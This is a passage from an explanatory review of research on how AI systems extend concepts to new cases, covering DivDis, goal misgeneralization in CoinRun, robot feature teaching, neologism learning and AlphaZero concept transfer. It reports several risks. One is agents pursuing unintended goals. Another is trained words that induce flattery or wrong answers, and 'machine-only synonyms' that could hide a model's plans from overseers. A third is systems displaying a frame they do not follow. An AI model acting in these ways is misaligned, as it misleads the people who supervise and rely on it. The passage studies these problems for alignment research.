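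In the second stage, a person labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head with the most correct answers. A single labeled picture of a cow on sand can be enough to choose between a head that detects the animal and one that detects the background. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

In one test of DivDis, every water bird in the training photographs appeared over water and every land bird over land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Using labels to choose between the independent networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On tumour images from a hospital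 not included in training, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative.

The results were weaker on a set of celebrity photographs where the misleading feature only partly matched the label. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

### What the unlabelled cases contribute

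The choice of unlabelled data influences which features the learner separates, and therefore which questions the system can generate. Armstrong gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, in which both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of each digit is also a feature that could predict the label. Unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1 would make the learner separate top from bottom, while images that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another would make it separate other features.

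In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how the choice of unlabelled data affects accuracy by varying how often the misleading feature gave the right answer in that data. DivDis worked best at 50%, which is the rate when the four combinations are equally common. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement directly, worked best at 0%, where the misleading feature is always wrong. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best setting.

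The cow and camel example shows why DivDis struggles at 0%. If every unlabelled photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal head and the background head always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is one bit, so DivDis penalizes the pair of heads the designer wants. At 100%, the two heads always agree, so neither method can separate them.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best network design or pretraining method could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that using more than two heads didn't meaningfully improve it. A designer who doesn't yet know how a concept will splinter can't be confident of choosing the right data or network.

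More recent theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learners that look for features whose relation to the label is stable across several environments. If the environments don't differ in how they affect the misleading features, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few varied environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) concludes that two models that agree on observed cases must also agree on new ones only under assumptions that connect the new cases to the old.

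### The coin game

Aligned AI applied a related approach to CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. A character starts at the far left of each level and must avoid obstacles that can end the attempt.

Running past the coin is an example of goal misgeneralization, which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, define as a system's capabilities generalizing successfully when its goal does not. More formally, let $R$ be the intended reward, $R'$ some other reward, and $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ the behaviour that would maximize each. An agent with behaviour $\pi$ misgeneralizes if

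$$\pi \approx \pi^{R} \approx \pi^{R'} \text{ in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \text{ in the new environment}$$

In the game CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. Their system, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), also explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards there. It compared what it found with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to $R$ and $R'$.

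ACE could then maximize the average of the two candidate rewards, or show a person one high-scoring picture for each candidate and ask which was right. After one answer, it trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
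|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The first row is a baseline, needed because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Standard training beat this baseline by 3.6 points, and ACE with one answer beat it by 16.2. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while ACE went back for the coin. These results are good evidence that ACE had found the intended goal, although it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Outside researchers can't easily check how ACE found the goal, because the algorithm is proprietary.

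ACE received no rewards in the new levels, but it did receive examples of coins in new places. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none. Designers who already suspect the problem can address it more easily by varying the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. ACE would be more useful when designers have not thought of the ambiguity, provided the system meets cases that reveal it.

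An AI system able to do science would probably notice both goals, but if the new levels give no rewards, no experiment in the game can show which one the designers meant. A system whose goal is already to run right also has no reason to find out which one they meant. These are objections to one commenter's argument that dangerous systems would be unlikely to have this problem, because any system able to do science would notice both goals and test which was right.

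*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a different remedy. Standard training maximizes average reward over many levels. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets, and minimax training aims to minimize the largest expected regret. If the coin is away from the end in one training level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, but its regret in that level is the whole reward.

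The paper proves that approximately maximizing average reward can produce goal misgeneralization and that minimax regret cannot. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training with randomized levels, though they did not always find the minimax solution. This remedy needs correct rewards in the unusual levels, so it helps where people can already judge the answer but doesn't extend a concept to cases they haven't judged.

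### When every candidate is wrong

Asking people to choose among candidates fails if no candidate makes the right distinction. Benoit and colleagues note that the second stage of DivDis can't make up for a missing hypothesis, since it only selects from those the first stage found. Suppose a system learned "death" from old medical records and formed two candidates, "the heart has stopped" and "breathing has stopped". During some heart operations, a machine takes over for the heart and lungs. Both candidates then classify the patient as dead, so the system finds no disagreement to ask people about.

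The most efficient way to choose questions is to ask people only about cases on which the heads disagree, but this makes such errors harder to find. Lee and colleagues also describe labelling a random sample, which they consider less efficient because many of the labels won't help to choose a head. But a random sample can reveal a mistake that all the heads share. If the heads are all wrong on the same 5% of cases, 16 random labels have a 56% chance of including at least one such case, and 60 have a 95% chance.

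When two heads disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a head that had learned the intended concept should be right in nearly all of 16 such disagreements. A split of ten to six would suggest that neither head had learned it, which a designer who stopped after one label would not discover.

Researchers could also look inside the network. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a "fragmentation score" to measure how consistently a network represents a concept across settings. The score is the share of ordered pairs of settings in which the internal direction that represents the concept in the first setting works no better than a random baseline in the second. Three settings give six ordered pairs, so two failures would give a score of 0.33. A high score would suggest that the network has no single version of the concept to extend, although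 it wouldn't show which distinction is missing.

### When people have no settled view

DivDis and ACE treat a human answer as correct, but the person may have no answer to give. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not yet expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not defined for the case. Asking more questions helps with the first kind, but with the second it may only record how somebody happened to respond. Armstrong observes that appeals to equality can make almost any behaviour seem right or wrong, depending on how one tells the story. If 60% of people would classify an intelligent Neanderthal as a person for some legal purpose, a system that asked one random respondent would adopt the minority's answer 40% of the time.

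Asking the same question in different ways and of different people would help reveal unsettled views. The system would still have to identify which rewordings should not change the answer. Critics of automated ontology identification also argue that recognizing unclear cases already requires knowledge of what people value.

If views turn out to be unsettled, the system can keep several candidate interpretations. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes a method that gives more weight to whichever of a network's prediction heads best fit a few new examples, without retraining the network. Two people with different views could then get different mixtures of the same heads. The method suits personal preferences better than a question such as who has legal rights, which needs one answer for everyone.

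Armstrong suggests combining the candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose a system trained on videos of happy people can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of them. It has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make one person happy or produce two videos. If it simply adds the totals, it will spend everything on videos. If it spends $x$ units on people and maximizes

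$$\log x + \log\big(2(100 - x)\big)$$

it will choose $x = 50$, making 50 people happy and producing 100 videos. Half the resources may go to waste, but neither goal is abandoned.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, objects that some extensions are exact opposites. All past evidence for a wish for a high bank balance fits equally well with a wish for a high balance until some future event and a low one afterwards. After the event, the two wishes would be directly opposed, leaving nothing to trade between them. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore such reversals unless something in people's preferences or behaviour points to them, just as scientists ignore "grue". He agrees that mixing doesn't work when values are truly opposed, as when one favours extreme suffering.

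This reply deals well with arbitrary reversals, but some opposed extensions have evidence behind them. If a patient is permanently unconscious and kept alive by a ventilator, "prevent death" may require doctors to continue treatment under one extension and allow them to stop under another. Doctors can't compromise between the two, so somebody has to decide, and the decision will partly create the rule instead of discovering it. Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments already make many such decisions when they clarify legal concepts for new situations.

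### Values that people call true afterwards

If decisions of this kind help create people's values, it is unclear what a system would preserve by extending those values. People may revise their values whenever a concept splinters, then describe the result as what they truly valued all along. Armstrong raises this objection with the example of contraception. People once had a bundle of desires that included having children and enjoying sex, and contraception let them pursue the second without the first. Most people now see this as compatible with what mattered before, but some still disagree, and people surveyed before contraception would have given mixed answers.

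Armstrong replies that extrapolation never required a fixed set of true values. People partly keep and partly adjust their values, and value extrapolation is the skill of doing this well, which people have to some degree despite many failures. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that human value has no true essence for a system to find, and aims instead for any extension that is adequate and survivable. Armstrong's favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what its writers intended but can be traced step by step.

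Not requiring a single correct answer makes the task easier, but somebody must still judge which answers are adequate. People's approval before a change is too strict a test, because many of the men who accepted the original phrase would have rejected votes for women. Approval afterwards is too lenient, because a system could win it by talking people into new values. Armstrong acknowledges that judging whether a concept has extended "well" depends on values that must themselves be extended. A designer could at least require that people reach the new view through steps they would have accepted beforehand, such as open argument and experience, though the concept of "open argument" could also splinter once AI systems take part in it.

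## Teaching new concepts to systems and to people

When none of a system's candidate concepts makes the right distinction, people can try to teach it one that does. They can also try to learn concepts that only the system has. Both still rely on examples and explanations, so they work only if the learner already has enough in common with the teacher to generalize as intended.

### Teaching a robot a feature before a preference

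Suppose a person wants a robot arm to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. A robot that doesn't represent distance from the laptop can't learn this preference from one demonstration, because too many other preferences would explain the same movement. The person may have wanted to keep the cup upright, or may like curved paths. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, propose that the person first teach the robot the feature, in this case distance from the laptop, and then the preference.

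The person teaches a feature by giving "feature traces". A trace is a movement that starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it is absent, without the feature ever getting stronger on the way. For closeness to the laptop, the person holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop and pulls it away until the distance feels comfortable. If the trace passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $\phi(s)$ is the strength of the feature in state $s$, then

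$$\phi(s_i) \ge \phi(s_j) \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

The person never has to give the feature a numerical value, a task people do unreliably. Each trace also contains many comparisons. One with 50 recorded states has $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ ordered pairs, and the robot looks for a function $\phi$ that preserves their order. The traces should cover different directions and heights, because a robot that saw only movements to the left might learn a feature that ignores the other side of the laptop.

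Once the robot has the feature, it can learn from ordinary demonstrations or corrections how much the person cares about it. Bobu and colleagues tested this with a seven-joint arm, and the features it learned closely matched the correct ones. When the robot lacked only some of the features, the preferences it learned generalized better than those of a neural network that had to work out the missing feature from the corrections. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method did better most of the time, but the advantage was less clear when novices did the teaching. Because of the pandemic, the novices moved a simulated arm online, which probably made their traces worse.

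These results are encouraging for features that people can act out, such as distance. Bobu and colleagues expect more difficulty with features such as slowing down near objects, and it is hard to imagine a movement that shows consent gradually going from full to none. The method also requires people to know what they are teaching. An earlier version, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), assumes that people who correct a robot know which aspect of the task they want to change. That assumption is reasonable for someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop, but not for someone who only feels that the robot is moving strangely.

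### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot also has to recognize when to ask for a new feature. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe two warning signs. One is that no preference over the robot's existing features makes sense of the person's behaviour. The other is that several networks with the same training interpret the behaviour differently. The robot can then ignore the person's correction, learn only a little from it, or stop and ask for help.

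Suppose the robot represents only the cup's height and tilt, and the person pushes the arm sideways. Neither feature changes, so the robot can't explain the push as a preference about height or tilt. It has to decide whether it lacks a feature or the person slipped, which is hard to do after only a few corrections.

The harder case is a push that goes sideways and slightly upwards. The robot can explain this push by assuming that the person wants the cup higher, so it may carry the cup higher over the laptop. Bobu and Peng call this "feature confusion" and say it is especially likely when a robot has a rich set of features, because some combination of them will explain almost any correction. The person would have to give more varied corrections until no single explanation fitted them all. A large network's many features may therefore make a missing concept harder to notice, even though they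 make it less likely that a concept is missing.

### Adding to the vocabulary for preferences

In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) describe PRESCA, a system that lets people state preferences in words and teach it any word it lacks. They tested it in a simple two-dimensional world based on Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can make a ladder from a plank, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept of being in one.

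The system could show the user random pictures and ask whether the agent is in the storage area, but this would waste most of the questions. If the answer were yes for 2% of the pictures, the system would need about 5,000 questions to find 100 positive examples. PRESCA instead asks how the new concept relates to one it already has. Here, the user says that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder. The system then takes five steps.

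1. The agent acts at random until "has broken ladder" changes from false to true. The state just before the change must be an example of being in the storage area.
2. The agent takes short random walks from such examples, because nearby states probably share the concept. The user labels these states until the system has 100 positive examples.
3. The user labels random states, most of which lie outside the storage area, until the system has 200 negative examples.
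4. The system trains a classifier on the labels, then trains the agent with a large penalty for entering any state that the classifier places in the storage area.
5. The system adds the concept to its vocabulary so that later users can refer to it without teaching it again.

If the system knows only a more distant concept, such as "has ladder", it first has to learn the concepts in between. The user can save time by drawing boxes around the relevant part of a few pictures, and the system then labels other pictures that contain similar patches. These automatic labels contain mistakes, so PRESCA uses them only for the intermediate concepts. The table shows how much help the system needed.

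| Concept the system already had | Labels needed | Boxes needed | Labels needed without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken ladder | 303 | 0 | 303 |
| Has ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at its destination | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In all three cases, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area. An agent with the original rewards always broke the user's rule, as the researchers had intended when they set those rewards. But the "user" was a program that answered every question correctly and drew exact boxes, and the results cover only these ten maps. A real user might mislabel pictures or misunderstand how the concepts are related, and someone who didn't know where broken ladders came from couldn't have given PRESCA its starting point.

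### The argument for new words

Language models already have words for most things people discuss, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that these words can mislead when people apply them to a model's concepts. For instance, researchers found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it something like "sentiment$_M$", with M for "machine", as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out how the model's concept differs from the human one.

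They also think the need for useful words would push researchers towards the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful again, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to help people understand the network, and a list of its answers leaves out too much.

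Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. But they point out that describing a house every time would be much less convenient than using the word, which also lets people form "houseboat" and "courthouse". According to Cao and Yang's *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a new concept is worth adding only if defining and using it takes less description in total than doing the same tasks without it. If a new word takes 400 words to explain and replaces a 40-word description each time, it starts to save words on the eleventh use.

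This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that people can't understand AI without them. It also leaves open whether a new word would work better than a well-written description, which experiments can help answer.

### Training one word and nothing else

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In neologism learning, researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google with downloadable weights, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

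1. They gave the new word the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
2. They took 700 questions and had a stronger model write answers that illustrated the concept, such as answers one sentence long. With three samples for each question, this gave 2,100 examples.
3. They added a request to each question, "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
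4. They adjusted the embedding so that the model came to prefer these answers to its usual ones, while every other weight stayed fixed.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used the same method and explain what the training minimizes. Let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the desired answer, and $\Delta_r$ the same amount for the rejected one. The loss is

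$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_c)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The first term favours the desired answer over the rejected one. By itself, it would also allow training to make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one became less likely still. The second term discourages this by rewarding an increase in the probability of the desired answer.

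Hewitt and colleagues tested the words on 100 new questions. The last three columns of the table show how far each kind of request moved the model from its usual answers toward the training answers, as a percentage of the difference between them. For example, the usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2, so a score of 98% means an average of about two sentences.

| Concept | Usual answers | Training answers | New word | Longer description based on the model's replies | Best one-word synonym from the model |
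|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
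| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for every simpler concept except long answers. They also worked for four of the five more complicated concepts, such as mentioning islands and related things. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead was much less effective for Gemma but worked quite well for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more capable models may be able to pick up this kind of concept without training.

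All of these concepts have ordinary English names, so teaching them doesn't test whether a new word can convey something that English can't easily express. Hewitt and colleagues came closer with "likely" answers, meaning answers that were more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. They trained new words for "likely", "short" and "numerical" together. When they asked for a likely answer, they got one 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with examples in the prompt.

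But the new word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, even when nobody asked for likely answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for an answer that was both likely and numerical, few answers were short, and only 24% were likely. Examples in the prompt did even worse on this combination, at 11%, so the new word for "likely" probably conveyed something about likelihood. Much of its success may still have come from making answers shorter.

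### What the model writes about its new words

Although the training examples never defined the new words, Gemma could sometimes describe them. For instance, it described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a Gemini model condense the replies into a single instruction. They tested each instruction by using it in place of the new word, a method they call "plug-in evaluation". On average, the instructions produced 83% of the intended change, compared with 92% for the new words.

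This test measures whether a description has the right effect, not whether it has the right meaning. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, even though it told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters and the new word only had to produce incorrect answers. Gemma's replies about the word for using "like" may also have contained "like" unusually often, and the researchers suspect that Gemini relied on this in the condensing step rather than on what the replies described.

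Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms. For the word that produced one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" had seemed wrong as a synonym. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms" because the words affect models in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning.

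Asking for "a record answer" didn't shorten the answers at all, so the effect isn't just a reaction to any odd request. But Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so similarities in their training might explain why they share the synonym. Many of the other synonyms resemble the word whose embedding the researchers used as a starting point. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word for using "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". These synonyms may reflect the starting points more than what the words came to mean in training.

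Machine-only synonyms could mislead anyone who supervises a model by reading what it writes. A person who saw "lack" in a model's description of its plans would probably not realize it meant "brief". Testing a description by its effects can reveal this mismatch, but only if someone thinks to measure the right effect.

### New words compared with fine-tuning and plain instructions

In December 2025, Park and colleagues compared new words with fine-tuning, which changes a model's existing behaviour by training it further. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Each new word required training 4,096 numbers, while LoRA required about 3.4 million. They tested both methods on Mistral 7B with two concepts, answers of under 50 words and answers suitable for young schoolchildren. The percentages again show how much of the intended change each method achieved.

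| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% (86.9% using the median) | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words did better than fine-tuning on both concepts and took nearly 40% less time to train. But some of the fine-tuned model's answers repeated the same sentences until they reached the length limit, which is why its average was so bad. Park and colleagues did not search for the best fine-tuning settings, and they call the comparison limited.

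The more informative comparison is with the written instruction, which, without any training, did about as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for children's answers. It had an advantage because the same instruction had produced the training answers. Still, the result supports the objection that existing words are often enough, at least when people can already say what they want. The low score for both words together also casts doubt on the hope that people could combine new words as freely as ordinary ones. In the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, however, combining words in one request worked quite well, and training the words in more varied sentences improved the results.

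New words are therefore most likely to be worth the effort when people can recognize a concept in examples but can't describe it. The published tests include few concepts of this kind.

### Finding AlphaZero's ideas

Researchers have tried to teach people chess concepts that only a machine had learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program, even though it was trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts in the program that people did not share.

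AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had rejected, and looked for something inside the network that was consistently stronger in the preferred one. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal state after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ its state in a rejected one. They searched for a list of weights $v$ that solves

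$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

$\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and making it small favours concepts that involve only a few parts of the network. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must also rule that out. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. In an earlier version of the study, they checked the general approach on concepts that people had already labelled. The condition held for 92% of new examples of strategic themes and for 76% of examples of features that another chess program, Stockfish, calculates.

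The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways.

- **Late learning:** They used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.
- **Teachability:** For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
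- **Novelty:** They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's internal states during AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns during grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the last two filters. The novelty filter shows that an idea is unusual in the grandmasters' games, but a player might understand the idea and avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

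### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

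| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which doesn't match its counts.) Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

One of the concepts used a familiar idea, provoking a weakness, for the unfamiliar purpose of preparing a long-term queen sacrifice. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left the opponent's king slightly exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept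 solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues struggled to put the concept into words and warn that their description may not fully capture it.

### What four players can show

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but based on the counts it should be at least 0.3. The gain is still probably larger than chance would explain, but by a much narrower margin.

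Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. The grandmasters might have learned to expect strange moves and looked harder for quiet or unnatural ones in the final test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they already search for unusual ideas. The final puzzles could also have been easier. Random assignment makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely across all the concepts together, but one could still arise by chance for a single concept with four puzzles.

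A control group would help distinguish these explanations. Some players could study AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then take the same final test. If they improved as much as the players who studied the concepts, the lessons would have taught AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. The researchers made this comparison for the AI students but not for the grandmasters, whose time was very limited. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so a failure could be due to the concept, the player or the puzzles.

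Schut and colleagues reasonably call their study a proof of concept. It provides good evidence that top experts can improve by studying examples chosen using a network's internal representations, but weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts the researchers extracted.

### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

Most people who work with an AI system can't train an embedding or extract a vector, but they can talk to the system. Subramonyam and colleagues describe "alignment games", in which a person and a system find and repair a difference between their concepts during a task. They call an interpretation of a request a "frame", which includes the attributes that matter, the preferred value of each, how the attributes depend on one another, any firm constraints and the order of priorities. With the poster for a five-year-old, for instance, the AI agent's frame may have left out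 the amount of text.

A person can repair the difference in three ways:

- **Change the information:** "This will be viewed from across a school hallway."
- **Change how the system reasons:** "Think of this more like a children's museum than a birthday party."
- **Change the frame directly:** "Prioritize readability over novelty."

The other side may accept the repair, reject it or follow only part of it, and its response helps show whether a difference remains. The exchange can end when any remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

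Subramonyam and colleagues apply this to a tool that writes quiz questions from textbooks. In an earlier study, teachers found that the tool had trouble identifying what to focus on. The researchers suggest the tool could show what it treats as signs of importance, such as how often a term appears. A teacher could remove that sign, ask what a student would need to understand to apply the idea of energy transfer to a new problem, and give more weight to causes. The teacher would then correct the tool's concept of importance instead of repeatedly asking for better questions.

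The framework has not yet been tried with users. Its examples reinterpret problems that other researchers had reported, and Subramonyam and colleagues say the mismatches they infer may not have been the real causes. They also stress that a displayed frame need not reveal how the model works. A system could display the frame its user would expect while doing something else, much as a human simulator gives the answer a person would give. Plug-in evaluation suggests a partial check, in which the teacher removes "how often a term appears" from the frame and sees whether the questions change. If they don't, either that sign never mattered or the display isn't connected to what the system does.

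Conversation is also less useful when a person doesn't notice a problem. Someone who dislikes a poster can start a repair, but a teacher may never discover that a plausible quiz left out the most important idea. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that systems could start some repairs themselves by asking which of two interpretations a person meant. A system would first have to recognize that its concept might differ from the person's, which is the same difficulty a robot has with a missing feature.

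### Preferences about unfamiliar things

A person who teaches a robot about laptops already has the concept and a preference about it. When only the system has a concept, it is less clear whether people can have preferences about it before they learn it. The grandmasters are an easy case because they already wanted to win, so they had a reason to value AlphaZero's bishop move once they understood why it helped. Many preferences about new things similarly follow from an older goal and a new fact. People who had never heard of bacteria still wanted to avoid disease, so they had reason to want clean water as soon as they learned how infections spread.

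People can also react to examples before they have a concept that explains their reactions. A client may reject three posters and accept a fourth without knowing what the rejected ones had in common. These reactions are evidence of a preference, but many concepts could explain them. Teaching the client one of those concepts could change how the client reacts to the next poster.

Teaching people a new concept may sometimes create a preference rather than reveal one they already had. Suppose a customer learns for the first time that a shop can infer pregnancy from purchases, and objects. The customer may already have cared about privacy in a way that covers this case, or the explanation may have produced the objection. Researchers could investigate by having a supporter and a critic of the practice each explain it accurately to a different group of people. If the groups reached similar judgements,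 those judgements probably came from values they already held. If the groups disagreed sharply, their teachers would have partly determined their preferences. This would be especially worrying if the teacher were an AI system trained to win people's approval.

Cao and Yang call another difficulty the "verifier gap". People can judge a new answer by standards they already have, but the value of a new concept may depend on questions that nobody can ask until they have it. The value of the concepts of entropy and the gene, for instance, became clear through later theories and technologies. People who have just learned a concept may therefore be unable to say how much it should matter to them.

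A person can have a general preference about things they don't yet understand, such as wanting to hear about anything they would object to if they understood it. This preference gives a system a reason to teach the person new concepts before acting on them. It doesn't determine what the person would want after learning them, or which way of teaching them would be fair.

### Concepts that nobody can teach

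The AlphaZero study shows that people can sometimes learn a concept that only a machine had. It can't show what share of such concepts they could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. They discarded 97.6% of the concepts, but that figure doesn't measure how many are unteachable. The filter kept a concept only if a student network mostly lacked it and could learn it, so a concept could also be discarded because the student already had it. The student also shared AlphaZero's design, so it may find some concepts easier than a person would. The search covered only concepts that a simple weighted sum could represent.

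The results for the five concepts on which scores didn't rise are similarly hard to interpret. The grandmasters had limited time and might have done better if they could have played out alternatives against AlphaZero. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim emphasize that a learner needs to be close enough to a new concept to learn it, and world champions are closer to AlphaZero's ideas than almost anyone else. The people who have to approve a system's decisions may not be able to learn a concept that a champion can.

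Researchers could better estimate what remains unteachable by measuring how much of a system's behaviour the taught concepts explain. For example, they could collect positions in which AlphaZero's move surprises grandmasters, teach the grandmasters every concept they can learn, and count how many of its moves in new positions still surprise them. If few did, the unteachable concepts would probably matter little to the choice of moves, but if many did, success with the teachable ones would provide little reassurance. In chess, the result of the game at least shows whether the surprising moves were good, but no such score shows whether a medical treatment respected a patient's wishes.

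People could also name a concept they can't learn. The new word might let them ask a model for more or less of it without understanding it, as a person can order a dish by its number on a menu. They could then judge the concept by its effects in cases they do understand. But they would still be relying on examples, and the word might have quite different effects in cases they can't judge.

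## Steering generalization with written reasons and training interventions

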